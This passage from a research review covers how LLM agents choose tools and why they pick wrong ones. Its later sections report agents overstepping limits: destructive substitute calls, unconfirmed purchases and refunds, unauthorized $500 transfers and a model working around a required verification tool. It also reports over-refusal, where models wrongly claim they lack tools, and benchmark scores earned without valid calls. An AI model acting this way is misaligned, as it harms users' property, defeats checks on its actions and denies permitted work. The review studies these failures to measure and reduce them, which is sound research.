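where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If the real search succeeds with probability *P*<sub>obs</sub>, its score in bits over random is

BoR = log<sub>2</sub>(*P*<sub>obs</sub> / *P*<sub>rand</sub>)

Each bit doubles the search's performance relative to chance, and a score of zero means the search performed the same as a random draw.

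Their example is a setup with 58 tools, which Anthropic described in 2025, and they assume that four of the tools are relevant to a task. If the shortlist has five tools, 53 are left out, and the chance that all four relevant ones are among them is (53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) = 0.69. A random shortlist therefore succeeds 31% of the time, and a perfect search scores log<sub>2</sub>(1 / 0.31) = 1.7 bits. If the shortlist has 20 tools, the chance that all four are left out is (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) = 0.17. A random shortlist then succeeds 83% of the time, and a perfect search scores only 0.28 bits. If the shortlist has all 58 tools, a perfect search scores zero.

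This result depends on the rule that one relevant tool is enough, which is reasonable if the four tools are alternatives. If the task needs all four, a random list of 20 contains them only 1.1% of the time, and a perfect search scores about 6.5 bits, so a list of 20 is still highly selective. The full catalog scores zero because the search has removed nothing, which does not mean that the model will choose at random.

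In a second paper, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used the measure to train a small program that sets the length of each shortlist. The program goes down the ranking one tool at a time and uses the similarity scores to decide whether to stop. The reward is log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *K*), minus a small penalty for each step, if the right tool is in the list, and zero if it is not. In a catalog of 370 functions, the reward before the penalty is 7.5 for finding the tool in a list of two and 6.2 for finding it in a list of five.

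The test of the resulting lists used 120 requests from BFCL and a catalog of 370 functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool for each request.

| Shortlist | Average length | Right tool in the list | Right choice when it is there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

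Over all 120 requests, the fixed list of five tools led to about two more correct choices than the adaptive lists. When the list included the right tool, the model chose correctly 93.1% of the time with the adaptive lists and 87.1% with the fixed list, but these percentages cover different requests. The adaptive lists leave out the right tool more often, mainly when it isn't ranked first, and the model makes most of its mistakes on those requests.

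The same happens with the 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth. Sonnet chose correctly 76.8% of the time when an adaptive list contained the right tool, compared with 60.9% when it was given five tools. But the adaptive lists contained the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Sonnet chose correctly only about 48% of the time overall with those lists.

Still, the two kinds of list produce different errors. With five-tool lists, the right tool was missing 19 times, and Sonnet chose wrongly about 13 times when it was listed. With the shorter adaptive lists, the right tool was missing about 28 times, and Sonnet chose wrongly about 6 times when it was listed. The test forced a choice, so every missing tool led to a wrong call. A real agent could search again or ask the user. If it reliably noticed when the right tool was missing, it would make about half as many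 wrong calls with adaptive lists as with five-tool lists.

Repantis and colleagues also report a benefit on hard requests, those for which the right tool ranks 6th to 20th. On ToolBench, the adaptive lists included the right tool for 16.7% of these requests. A fixed list of five included it for none, because it can't contain a tool ranked below fifth. Over all requests, the fixed list of five included the right tool slightly more often than the adaptive lists did (64.7% against 61.9%), and a fixed list of 20 included it for 77.3%. The adaptive program also needs a decent ranking. When BM25 ranked the tools on another benchmark, MetaTool, the program showed 81 of 100 candidates on average.

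### Do current models still need a shortlist?

If long lists no longer confused models, a system could skip the search whenever the catalog fits into the model's input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ComplexMCP* with 315 tools, about half of which belong to seven simulated apps for uses such as messaging, shopping and stock trading. They wrote 47 tasks by hand and judged each run by the final state of the apps.

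In one experiment, four models received the tools they needed plus a growing number of distractors. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed clearly fewer tasks once the list exceeded 300 tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were mostly unaffected. Neither is among the newest models, so a few hundred tools probably don't overwhelm current ones by their number alone.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared the full list with several kinds of search. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed.

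| What the model sees | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| The top 60 from one search | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| The top 30 from one search | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Results of its own repeated searches | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Search did more harm here than a long list. Part of the reason is that the search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was among the worst on ToolRet, and a better one would presumably narrow the gap. But many of the tasks need tools that the request doesn't hint at. Before sending a message, for example, an agent may have to look up the recipient's identifier and remove a block on the contact, and a search based on the words "send a message" is unlikely to find the tool for removing blocks. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools, so a list of 30 can't include them all.

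The shortlists didn't make the agents more careful either. Gemini made fewer unintended changes with 30 tools than with the full list, but it also made far fewer correct ones. For every 100 correct changes, it made about 13 unintended ones with 30 tools and 5 with the full list. For Claude Opus 4, the figure was about 10 in both cases.

Cost is a stronger reason to search. Descriptions of all the ComplexMCP tools take up about 30,000 tokens, and the model receives them again at every step, so a task with 11 tool calls uses about 360,000 tokens on descriptions. Providers charge a reduced rate for repeated text. Anthropic's tool search accepts catalogs of up to 10,000 tools. Describing that many would take almost a million tokens per step at ComplexMCP's average length, and more than nine million at the average length in Anthropic's 58-tool example, where the definitions take up about 55,000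 tokens.

For catalogs of that size, letting the model run its own searches seems to be the best option Li and colleagues tried. With each model, it beat both fixed shortlists, and it cut the initial prompt from about 30,000 tokens to fewer than 400. For a catalog of a few hundred tools, their results suggest that showing the model every tool is better, at least when the alternative is a weak search and the tasks depend on tools that the user never mentions.

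## Why does a model pick the wrong tool when the right one is in view?

A model can call the wrong tool even when the right one is on its shortlist. In Repantis and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this about 13% of the time with lists of five tools. Experiments on small open models mostly point to a cause other than overlooking the right tool, so making that tool more prominent may not help.

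### Measuring attention to each tool

A language model draws on its prompt through a mechanism called attention. At each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what it computes next. This happens in every layer (one stage of the computation), and within each layer in several parallel units called heads. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, added up the weights on each tool's definition at the end of the prompt, just before the model has to choose. If a definition occupies the tokens *K*, its attention in one layer is

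*m*(*K*) = (1 / *H*) Σ<sub>*h*</sub> Σ<sub>*k* ∈ *K*</sub> *A*<sub>*hk*</sub>

where *H* is the number of heads and *A*<sub>*hk*</sub> is the weight that head *h* gives token *k*. Chen then averages over the layers.

The test used 300 BFCL tasks that each offer several tools. Three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters attempted every task, and 198 of the 900 attempts named the wrong tool. In 80% of these failures, the model gave the right tool more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. The model gave the tool it picked more attention than the right one in only about 10% of failures.

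The attention sum favours long definitions because they have more tokens, but that would produce this result only if right tools tended to have longer definitions than wrong ones. A bigger problem is that software calculated how probable each function name was as the next piece of text and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of letting the model write the call freely. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right function 92.9% of the time instead of 78.0%. That is about 64 errors in 900 attempts instead of 198, so the test format caused at least 134 of the failures.

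Attention was also related to success in the freely written calls. Chen compared the attention on the right tool with the average for the other tools. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed call, the right tool's lead was larger in the successful call 79% of the time. The model usually doesn't ignore the right tool, but that tool stands out less when the model goes wrong.

### A failure at the readout

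Chen tried to repair the 198 failures by editing the prompt and by changing the model's internal computation.

| Change | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the right tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the probability of the right name at the output | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
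| Increase attention to the right tool | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steer the internal state towards the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

Listing the right tool first repaired about 36 failures and broke about 36 successes. Chen reports that the best prompt edit repaired 23% of failures, while the internal changes repaired 59% to 91%. Chen concludes that the failure occurs at the readout.

A model's layers each update, in turn, a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the last layers turn it into a probability for each possible next token. This last step is called the readout. If the readout fails, the model gives another tool's name a higher probability even though the information that identifies the right tool has reached the model's computation.

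The location of the effect supports this. On constructed tasks with two models, increasing attention to the right tool only in the last quarter of the layers raised success from 82% to 99%. Doing the same in the earliest layers made the right tool less likely.

However, the comparison between prompt edits and internal changes is uneven, because all three internal changes push the model towards an answer the researcher already knows. Raising the probability of the right tool's name nearly supplies that answer. The success of these changes shows that a push at this point is enough to correct the choice, but it doesn't prove that the error began there.

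Chen also notes that the last two changes in the table repaired largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one change repaired, 87% were repaired by both. But this figure adds little, because the overlap would be 83% even if each change repaired a random 91% of the failures.

Better evidence comes from a selector that doesn't know the right tool. When the model's two most probable tool names are close in probability, the selector takes the model's top three candidates and picks the one that receives the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the BFCL tasks and from 75.9% to 90.7% on the Seal-Tools benchmark. Attention therefore contains information about the right tool that the forced choice misses.

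Most of the benefit disappears in ordinary use. When Chen gave the models the selector's recommendation as a hint and let them write freely, the share of fully correct calls rose by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. In scripted airline conversations with several steps, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points. Even when the right tool was known, increasing attention to its definition did not improve the arguments overall, because argument values come mainly from the request.

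The model's choice also depends heavily on the tool's name. Chen found that increasing attention to everything in the right tool's definition except its name repaired 43.9% of failures but broke 38.7% of successes, and accuracy fell to 57.4%.

### Reading the choice from the hidden state

Other researchers look for the model's choice of tool in its hidden state, often with a linear probe. For each tool, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. If this simple calculation identifies the chosen tool, the hidden state contains that information in an accessible form.

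In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a closely related method. For each tool, they run a few example requests and average the model's hidden states from just before it writes a tool name. For a new request, they predict the tool whose average is most similar in direction to the new hidden state. With 15 very different tools and requests written to fit exactly one of them, the prediction was right 94% to 98% of the time.

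A harder test used 995 requests from the MetaTool benchmark, each with ten similar candidate tools. The last column shows results for BGE-small, a small text encoder that was given only the request, without the tool list or anything from inside the language model.

| Model | Its own answer | Read from its hidden state | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 43% | 75% |
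| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 77% | 75% |

The encoder did about as well as the best hidden states. The right tool may therefore be readable from the hidden state only because that state reflects what the request is about, even if the model has not chosen a tool.

The same doubt applies to a more striking result. Before training on instructions, Gemma 3 4B wrote the right function name for only 3% of BFCL requests, yet Wu and colleagues could read the right function from its hidden state for 75%. The text encoder reached 81% from the requests alone, so the hidden-state result may not mean that the model chose correctly and failed to output its choice.

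A more informative test is whether the hidden state predicts a model's own mistakes. Gemma 3 4B gave 274 wrong answers on MetaTool, and its hidden state predicted the wrong tool it chose in 156 of them. The text encoder predicted that tool in 73, and picking the tool whose description was most similar to the request predicted it in 106. Gemma's hidden state thus contains information specific to Gemma's choice. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state did barely better than description similarity (104 against 97 of 227 errors), and for Qwen 3 4B it did worse.

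The result for Gemma seems to conflict with Chen's. In Chen's failures the right tool usually had the most attention, whereas Gemma's hidden state favoured the wrong tool in more than half of its errors. The likely explanation is that the studies measured different stages of the model's processing. Chen's measure averages attention over all layers, while Wu and colleagues read the hidden state at the last one, after most of the readout. Both results would follow if a model gathers information about the right tool and its late layers then shift the choice to another. This is still a guess, because the studies also used different models and tasks.

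### Steering the choice

The averages can also change which tool a model calls. To switch from tool *a* to tool *b*, Wu and colleagues take their averages *t<sub>a</sub>* and *t<sub>b</sub>* and replace the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*t<sub>b</sub>* − *t<sub>a</sub>*)

once, just before the name. If *h* starts exactly at *t<sub>a</sub>*, an *α* of 0.5 moves it halfway to *t<sub>b</sub>*, and an *α* of 1 moves it all the way. As one would expect, the model's choice rarely changes below 0.5 and usually changes by 0.7.

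At 0.7, models with at least four billion parameters wrote the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools. Gemma 3 27B did so for 163 pairs, and for none without steering. An earlier version of the study reported 77% to 100%, but those figures mostly measured whether the name began correctly.

Models write tool names one token at a time, and steering acts only before the first token. Four of the 15 tools, including `get_weather` and `get_news`, begin with `get_` and share their first token. Steering can't switch the model between these tools because the model writes the rest of the name without steering. On BFCL requests where the two names began with different words, steering changed the call in 38 to 70 of 93 cases, depending on the model. Where the names began with the same word, it succeeded in none of 116 cases with any of the three models.

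The same weakness appears with groups of related web services. One list had three services from each subject area, and the names of those three began alike. Steering moved Gemma 3 4B to the right area every time but to the right service only 37% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three at random. The method might therefore switch a model from `delete_event` to `update_event`, but probably not from `event_delete` to `event_update`.

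The experiments also help explain why wrong calls look reasonable. Once a model has written the wrong tool's name, it fills in arguments that fit that tool, so the call passes a schema check. When steering changed a weather call into a search call, the argument changed from the location "Tokyo" to the query "weather in Tokyo". Writing the new tool's name into the prompt, without steering, produced suitable arguments just as often as steering did in two of three models.

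### Limits, and what is unknown about frontier models

Steering, like Chen's most effective repairs, requires knowing which tool is right. It also changes little besides the choice of tool. When Wu and colleagues tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" without changing the tool, they failed in all 30 attempts. Steering to a tool's full name worked 63% to 75% of the time with 15 tools, but only 20% to 25% with 150. In recorded customer-service conversations, steering switched 31% to 43% of calls, but the researchers didn't continue the conversations to see whether the tasks succeeded.

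The largest model Wu and colleagues studied has 27 billion parameters, and Chen's largest has 32 billion. Neither study shows whether the same readout failure occurs in closed models such as Claude or GPT, because outsiders can't inspect their attention or hidden states. When a model writes out its reasoning before the call, it may already name a tool in that text, so the error could occur well before the final readout. Chen switched reasoning off in Qwen3-8B, one of the newer models in the study.

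Outsiders can still change what a closed model sees and observe how its choices change.

### Unfamiliar names

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the right tool in about 1,000 tasks from BFCL and Seal-Tools and left the other tools alone. In one condition, they gave it a new name that shared no significant words with the old one. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, with the same description and arguments. In another, they kept the name but rewrote the description, and in a third, they added two or three tools with similar names but different functions. The table shows the share of requests for which the model named the wrong tool.

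| Model | Original | Right tool renamed | Description rewritten | Similar names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

Renaming the tool did the most harm to every model, even though the description still explained what the tool does. The larger models made fewer errors throughout, but their error rates rose by a larger factor, about fivefold for GPT-6.1 Sol. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped them match the request to the description, but they ran without it.

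These rates overstate misrouting because they also count calls to tools that aren't in the list. In the example where `send_email` becomes `msg_dispatch`, the only other tool searches for recipes, so a model that errs will probably call `send_email`, which the server would reject.

Another example carries more risk. A user asks for the euro–dollar rate on 1 January 2022, but the right tool, `currency_conversion.get_rate`, has been renamed `fx_historical_lookup`. The list still contains `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, which runs without an error and returns today's rate. The figures in the table don't separate these two kinds of error.

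To find out why names matter so much, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked six open models for a tool call ten times per request. On average, the most common name made up 61% to 78% of the answers, so the models strongly favored certain names even without a list. The researchers then sorted 300 requests into five groups by the strength of this preference. When the right tool had the favored name, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly for about 5% to 6% of requests in every group. When the right tool had a different name and a reworded description, the error rate rose from 18.3% in the group with the weakest preference to 79.0% in the group with the strongest.

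These habits are consistent with a readout failure. A model may connect the request with the right description and still give a familiar tool name a higher probability than an unfamiliar one. This would also explain why Chen's prompt edits had so little effect, since moving or repeating a tool's definition doesn't change the tool's name.

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues increased the model's attention to the names and descriptions of all the tools, without indicating the right one, whenever a probe detected a conflict between the model's habit and the tool list. With the right tool renamed, this cut the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.4% to 8.6%. More attention to the whole list helped, even though Chen found that the right tool usually had the most attention already.

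The findings are compatible because Chen's result only compares tools with one another. The right tool can rank first among the listed tools even if the list as a whole influences the model too little to overcome habit. Overlooking may therefore still be part of the explanation, but the model would be neglecting the whole list rather than one tool in it.

Steering with Wu and colleagues' method, by contrast, strengthened the habits. In Qi and colleagues' test, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 22.7% to 15.1% with the original tool names, but raised it from 50.4% to 54.2% when the right tool was renamed.

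### Preferences among equivalent tools

Names and wording also influence the choice when several tools would do equally well. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave models groups of equivalent web services and measured how unevenly they chose among them. Some models strongly favoured particular services. Others had only weak preferences among services but strongly favoured certain positions in the list, and a few had strong preferences for both service and position. Rewording the general instructions changed which tools the models favoured but didn't remove the bias.

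*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) studies such preferences by varying the names and structure of equivalent tools one factor at a time. Because position matters too, it balances the order and estimates the effects with a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing tool *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *e*<sup>*v<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*v<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

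Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of the contributions from the tool's name, description, arguments and position. The formula shows why a preference does the most harm when a choice is close. If two tools are otherwise equal, wording that adds 1 to one tool's *v<sub>i</sub>* raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If that tool starts 4 points behind, the same wording raises its probability only from 2% to 5%.

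According to the same paper, Faghih and colleagues found in 2025 that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold.

Such a preference could cause harm when one tool sends an email and the other only drafts it, but studies of equivalent tools can't measure how often the preference would outweigh a real difference in function.

Wu and colleagues tested models on MetaTool, where the ten candidate tools are similar but only one counts as correct. Shuffling the list changed the answer for roughly 13% to 17% of requests, depending on the model. Repeating a request with the same order changed it for about 1% or less, so random variation explains little of the effect. Chen found that the right tool's lead in attention also depended on position. It was smaller in the middle of the list than at either end, but this hardly affected the choice on Chen's easy tasks.

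### Are names the main problem?

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on single-step tasks with 16 simulated tools. It compared changes to the tools' names and descriptions with changes to the user's request, the results the tool returned, and the messages about whether the call had worked.

| What changed | Success | Most common failure |
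|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | – |
| Names and descriptions | 91.8% | Wrong tool (89.1% of failures) |
| The request | 77.3% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Messages about whether the call worked | 68.8% | Misjudging what happened (97.6%) |
| Returned results | 45.5% | Incorrect values (91.7%) |

When part of the returned results was missing, success fell to 14.2%. Some of those tasks may have been nearly impossible, since a human judge could recover at least part of the answer in only 41 of 60 cases.

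When Zheng and colleagues changed only the names, the success rate was 93.0%, so the changes did much less harm than Qi and colleagues found. One reason is that Zheng and colleagues included mild changes, such as a readable alternative name. But even with their heaviest changes to names and descriptions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas the closely related V4.1-Flash chose wrongly for 31.4% of Qi and colleagues' requests with a renamed tool. Zheng and colleagues' tasks were easier, with almost no errors before the changes. Their results suggest that a strange name does little harm when nothing else makes the choice difficult.

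Tool names and descriptions can still matter a lot for particular models and tools. GPT-5.4 mini completed only 21 of 30 tasks when both were altered. When Zheng and colleagues put explicit alternative names beside the altered ones, it completed all 30. Chen's prompt edits repeated information that the model already had, but Zheng's alternative names added a familiar name, which may be why they worked so much better.

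Missing or corrupted results lower success the most, but they rarely lead to a wrong tool in this benchmark, because the model has already made its call when it receives them. Models picked a wrong tool in about 20% of runs with unclear requests, compared with about 7% of runs with changed names and descriptions, calculated by multiplying each failure rate by the share of wrong tools. The unclear requests were indirect, left details out, contained distractions or contradicted themselves, and the distractions did the most harm.

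## What do agents do when the tool they need is missing?

If the right tool isn't on the shortlist, the agent can't complete the task with any of the listed tools. It can still respond well by searching again, doing the part of the task that is possible, or telling the user what it can't do. Models often call a similar tool instead, and in one benchmark the substitute was frequently destructive.

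### Why similar tools remain

The search may have missed a tool that exists, as often happened in Shi and colleagues' tests. An administrator may have withheld the tool, for instance by letting an agent read and create calendar events but not change them. Or nobody may have built it. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a model that can look up student records but is asked for a student's grades.

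A similarity search returns its top results whether or not any of them fits. If a calendar agent has no `update_event`, a search for "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM" will still return `search_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. The list doesn't show that a tool is missing, so the model has to work out from the descriptions that none of these moves an appointment. If it doesn't and calls one of them, the call will look reasonable because the tools act on the same calendar and take similar arguments.

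### Destructive substitutes

BFCL's missing-function version withholds a needed function for one extra turn and supplies it later. The reference contains no call in that turn. The table compares Kovalenko and Redchych's CAREFUL-Bench results for this version with those for the base version, where the function is present. The last two columns show how many conversations passed BFCL's checker but failed the effect-aware score.

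| Model | Collateral destructive calls, function present | Collateral destructive calls, function missing | Unsafe passes, function present | Unsafe passes, function missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 17 | 129 | 8 | 43 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 21 | 118 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 48 | 104 | 29 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24 | not reported | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | not reported | 5 | 22 |

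The extra turns make the conversations only 27% longer, too little to explain xLAM-2-3B's sevenfold rise. Neither xLAM model asked any questions in the missing-function version. Haiku's totals imply 110 collateral calls across the missing-function and missing-information versions, so the problem isn't limited to small open models. Sonnet made few such calls when it had the right function, but its unsafe passes rose more than fourfold when that function was missing.

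Granite passed only 1% of the missing-function conversations, and it made too many calls when the right tool was missing. In the base version, where it had the right tool, it made too few, with no call in 120 turns that required one.

Some of these calls may be defensible. An agent that completes the part of a request it can do may be penalized, because the reference expects no call in the extra turn. *UniACE* (2026), another evaluation framework, uses a language model to judge the same BFCL conversations and gives credit for a valid workaround, or for partial completion with an explanation. It fails agents that use an unrelated tool or a dangerous workaround. If a calendar agent without `update_event` deletes the dentist appointment and creates a new one, whether that workaround is valid or dangerous depends on what is lost in the deletion.

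### Do stronger models notice the gap?

Some agents decline the task or ask for clarification, at least in simpler tests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification, and it scores only if it gets both right. Pairs in which one version lacked a necessary tool were the easiest of eight kinds, with a mean score of 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.0% and GPT-4o 38.0%. Whenever Gemini or Opus completed the feasible version, it also declined the infeasible one.

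There were only 30 to 39 pairs of each kind, and each model attempted them once. The test may also miss some substitutions, because its automatic check looks for the state-changing calls that the original task intended. If an agent makes a different destructive call, the only remaining check may be a language model that reads the final answer. Some individual runs did include workarounds. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then made unauthorized transfers of $500. Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verification tool.

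In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools. For each task, they collected successful runs by three models and removed every tool that all the runs had used. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. The researchers instructed each model to judge feasibility first and stop if a required tool was unavailable.

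GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of tasks, the lowest rate among nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. Liu and colleagues found a similar rate for GPT-5.5, which failed to decline in 22% of the pairs whose feasible version it had completed. The customer-service tasks from τ-bench were much harder, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued in 99.1% of them.

Agents sometimes continue without calling a substitute. Some models gave the expected answer without the necessary tools. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tool, possibly because it had seen the benchmark's answers in training.

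Separating planning from execution helped a lot. When Qwen3.5-122B worked alone, it wrongly continued in 57.8% of infeasible tasks. When it only planned and another model made the calls, the rate fell to 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the other model. A planner has to list the capabilities a task requires before any tool is called, which may reveal that one is missing. But these rates cover only infeasible tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the planner also stops tasks it could have completed.

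### How training teaches substitution

Kovalenko and Redchych trace the habit to training data. In the study that preceded CAREFUL-Bench, they trained Qwen3-4B on tasks from their simulated office and on public examples of tool use. In the cleaned mix, all 14,999 public examples contained a call. Some office requests needed no tool, but none of the tools offered with them looked suitable. The model therefore never saw an example in which a tool matched the topic of a request but could not do what was asked, and no call was made.

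BFCL's irrelevance prompts offer only functions that don't fit the request. The model correctly declined 88.8% of them before this training and 75.0% afterwards. In the sampled failures, it called the function closest in topic and made up the missing arguments. It used a tool that computes the internal rate of return when asked for the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant.

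Training for reasoning may be a second cause. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and one tool that was irrelevant to it. Qwen2.5-7B called that tool anyway or made up a suitable one in 54.7% of cases. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct tool use, the rate was 63.6% if the model acted directly and 100% if it had to reason first. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks also rose, from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a test that measured only successful calls would have shown an improvement. The rate of irrelevant and made-up calls also rose when they trained the model on mathematics problems without tools.

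Reasoning doesn't always make matters worse. Cheng and colleagues found that turning it on reduced wrongful continuation from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest model in the family. In their instructions, they explicitly asked whether the task was feasible, which may have directed the reasoning towards the missing tool instead of a way around it.

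### Over-calling and over-refusing

Training models on examples of declining, the obvious remedy, can teach them the wrong behavior. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on different data mixes. The last column gives the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds the model made without the user's confirmation across 547 tasks in a simulated shop not used in training.

| Training data | Accuracy when a call is needed | Irrelevance prompts declined | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
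|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Raw mix, with refusal templates | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Clean mix, templates filtered out | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Clean mix plus tasks with the tool removed | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Clean mix plus near-miss declines | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

The raw training mix contained public examples with stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on it, the model made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests. In 255 of those, it wrote that it lacked access to the tool it had been given. It scored high on irrelevance prompts because it refused nearly everything. Kovalenko and Redchych dropped 1,751 examples containing these refusals, which restored most of the accuracy but also removed the examples that had taught the model to decline.

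They then added office tasks in which the necessary tool was missing and the right answer was a short explanation. This didn't improve the irrelevance score. They attribute this to the model having learned to decline when no tool looked suitable, whereas BFCL always offers a function with a plausible name.

Near-miss declines are training examples in which the needed tool is missing and the model declines to call a similar one. Kovalenko and Redchych built them from public requests that had led to a tool call, replacing each request's tools with one to three tools on a similar topic from other examples. They kept only the requests that the original model declined, and used its answers as the training targets. With 1,500 of these examples, the irrelevance score rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, level with the original model's.

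In the shop, however, unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 24 to 64, and success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had learned a sharper choice between calling a tool and declining, which left no room for asking for confirmation. Each mix was trained only once, but the increase in destructive calls is large, and it means that a model can get a better irrelevance score while behaving more dangerously.

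Smaller models can also learn to make fewer tool calls. After training on tasks with the tool removed, Falcon3-3B made an average of 0.01 calls per shop task, compared with 6.20 after training on the clean mix, and its success rate fell by half. Other training can have the opposite effect. Kovalenko and Redchych gave Qwen3-4B further training on pairs that favoured a call over a stock refusal. It then declined only 36.2% of the irrelevance prompts, while its accuracy on user-contributed requests that needed a call rose by about three points.

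If a test rewards only not calling a tool, a model can pass it either through good judgment or because it is unable to make calls. In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych reported that Phi-4-mini scored 100% on BFCL's irrelevance prompts and 0% on every category that requires a call. The model mostly wrote prose or Python code, and BFCL's software couldn't find a call in any of its answers. When Kovalenko and Redchych read the answers more leniently, the irrelevance score fell to 87.5%.

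*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes the reverse error, in which a small security model scored 0.650 on a tool-use test without producing any valid calls, because the test gave credit for mentioning a tool's name. A related model that did make calls scored 0.660. Liu and colleagues' paired tasks avoid both problems because an agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses.

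### From declining to finding another tool

*ToolBeHonest*, a 2024 benchmark, removed a necessary tool or offered one that couldn't quite do the job. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models of the time scored only 37% to 45% at recognizing unsolvable tasks.

Relign, a training method first released in 2024, gave models two alternatives to calling a listed tool: "change tools" and "talk to user". Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, trained models to prefer a correct call to either alternative, and either alternative to a bad call. Some training tasks had mismatched tools, and some had missing arguments. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of bad calls fell from 50.8% to 14.6%, and the share of tasks handled reliably rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. Bad calls include invented arguments and needless repeats, so the improvement isn't all due to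 fewer calls to substitute tools.

When2Call tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that it can't answer, and answering directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question requires a tool. For the unanswerable questions, Ross and colleagues kept the request close to the tool's subject, as in the example of records and grades. They also trained two models on this kind of data in two ways. One method used only correct responses. The other, preference training, pairs a correct response with a wrong one and makes the correct one more probable. The table gives the results on BFCL.

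| Training | 4B model: correct calls | 4B model: correct declines | 8B model: correct calls | 8B model: correct declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling data | 57.9% | 41.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Correct When2Call responses added | 51.7% | 67.5% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Preference training on When2Call | 54.0% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

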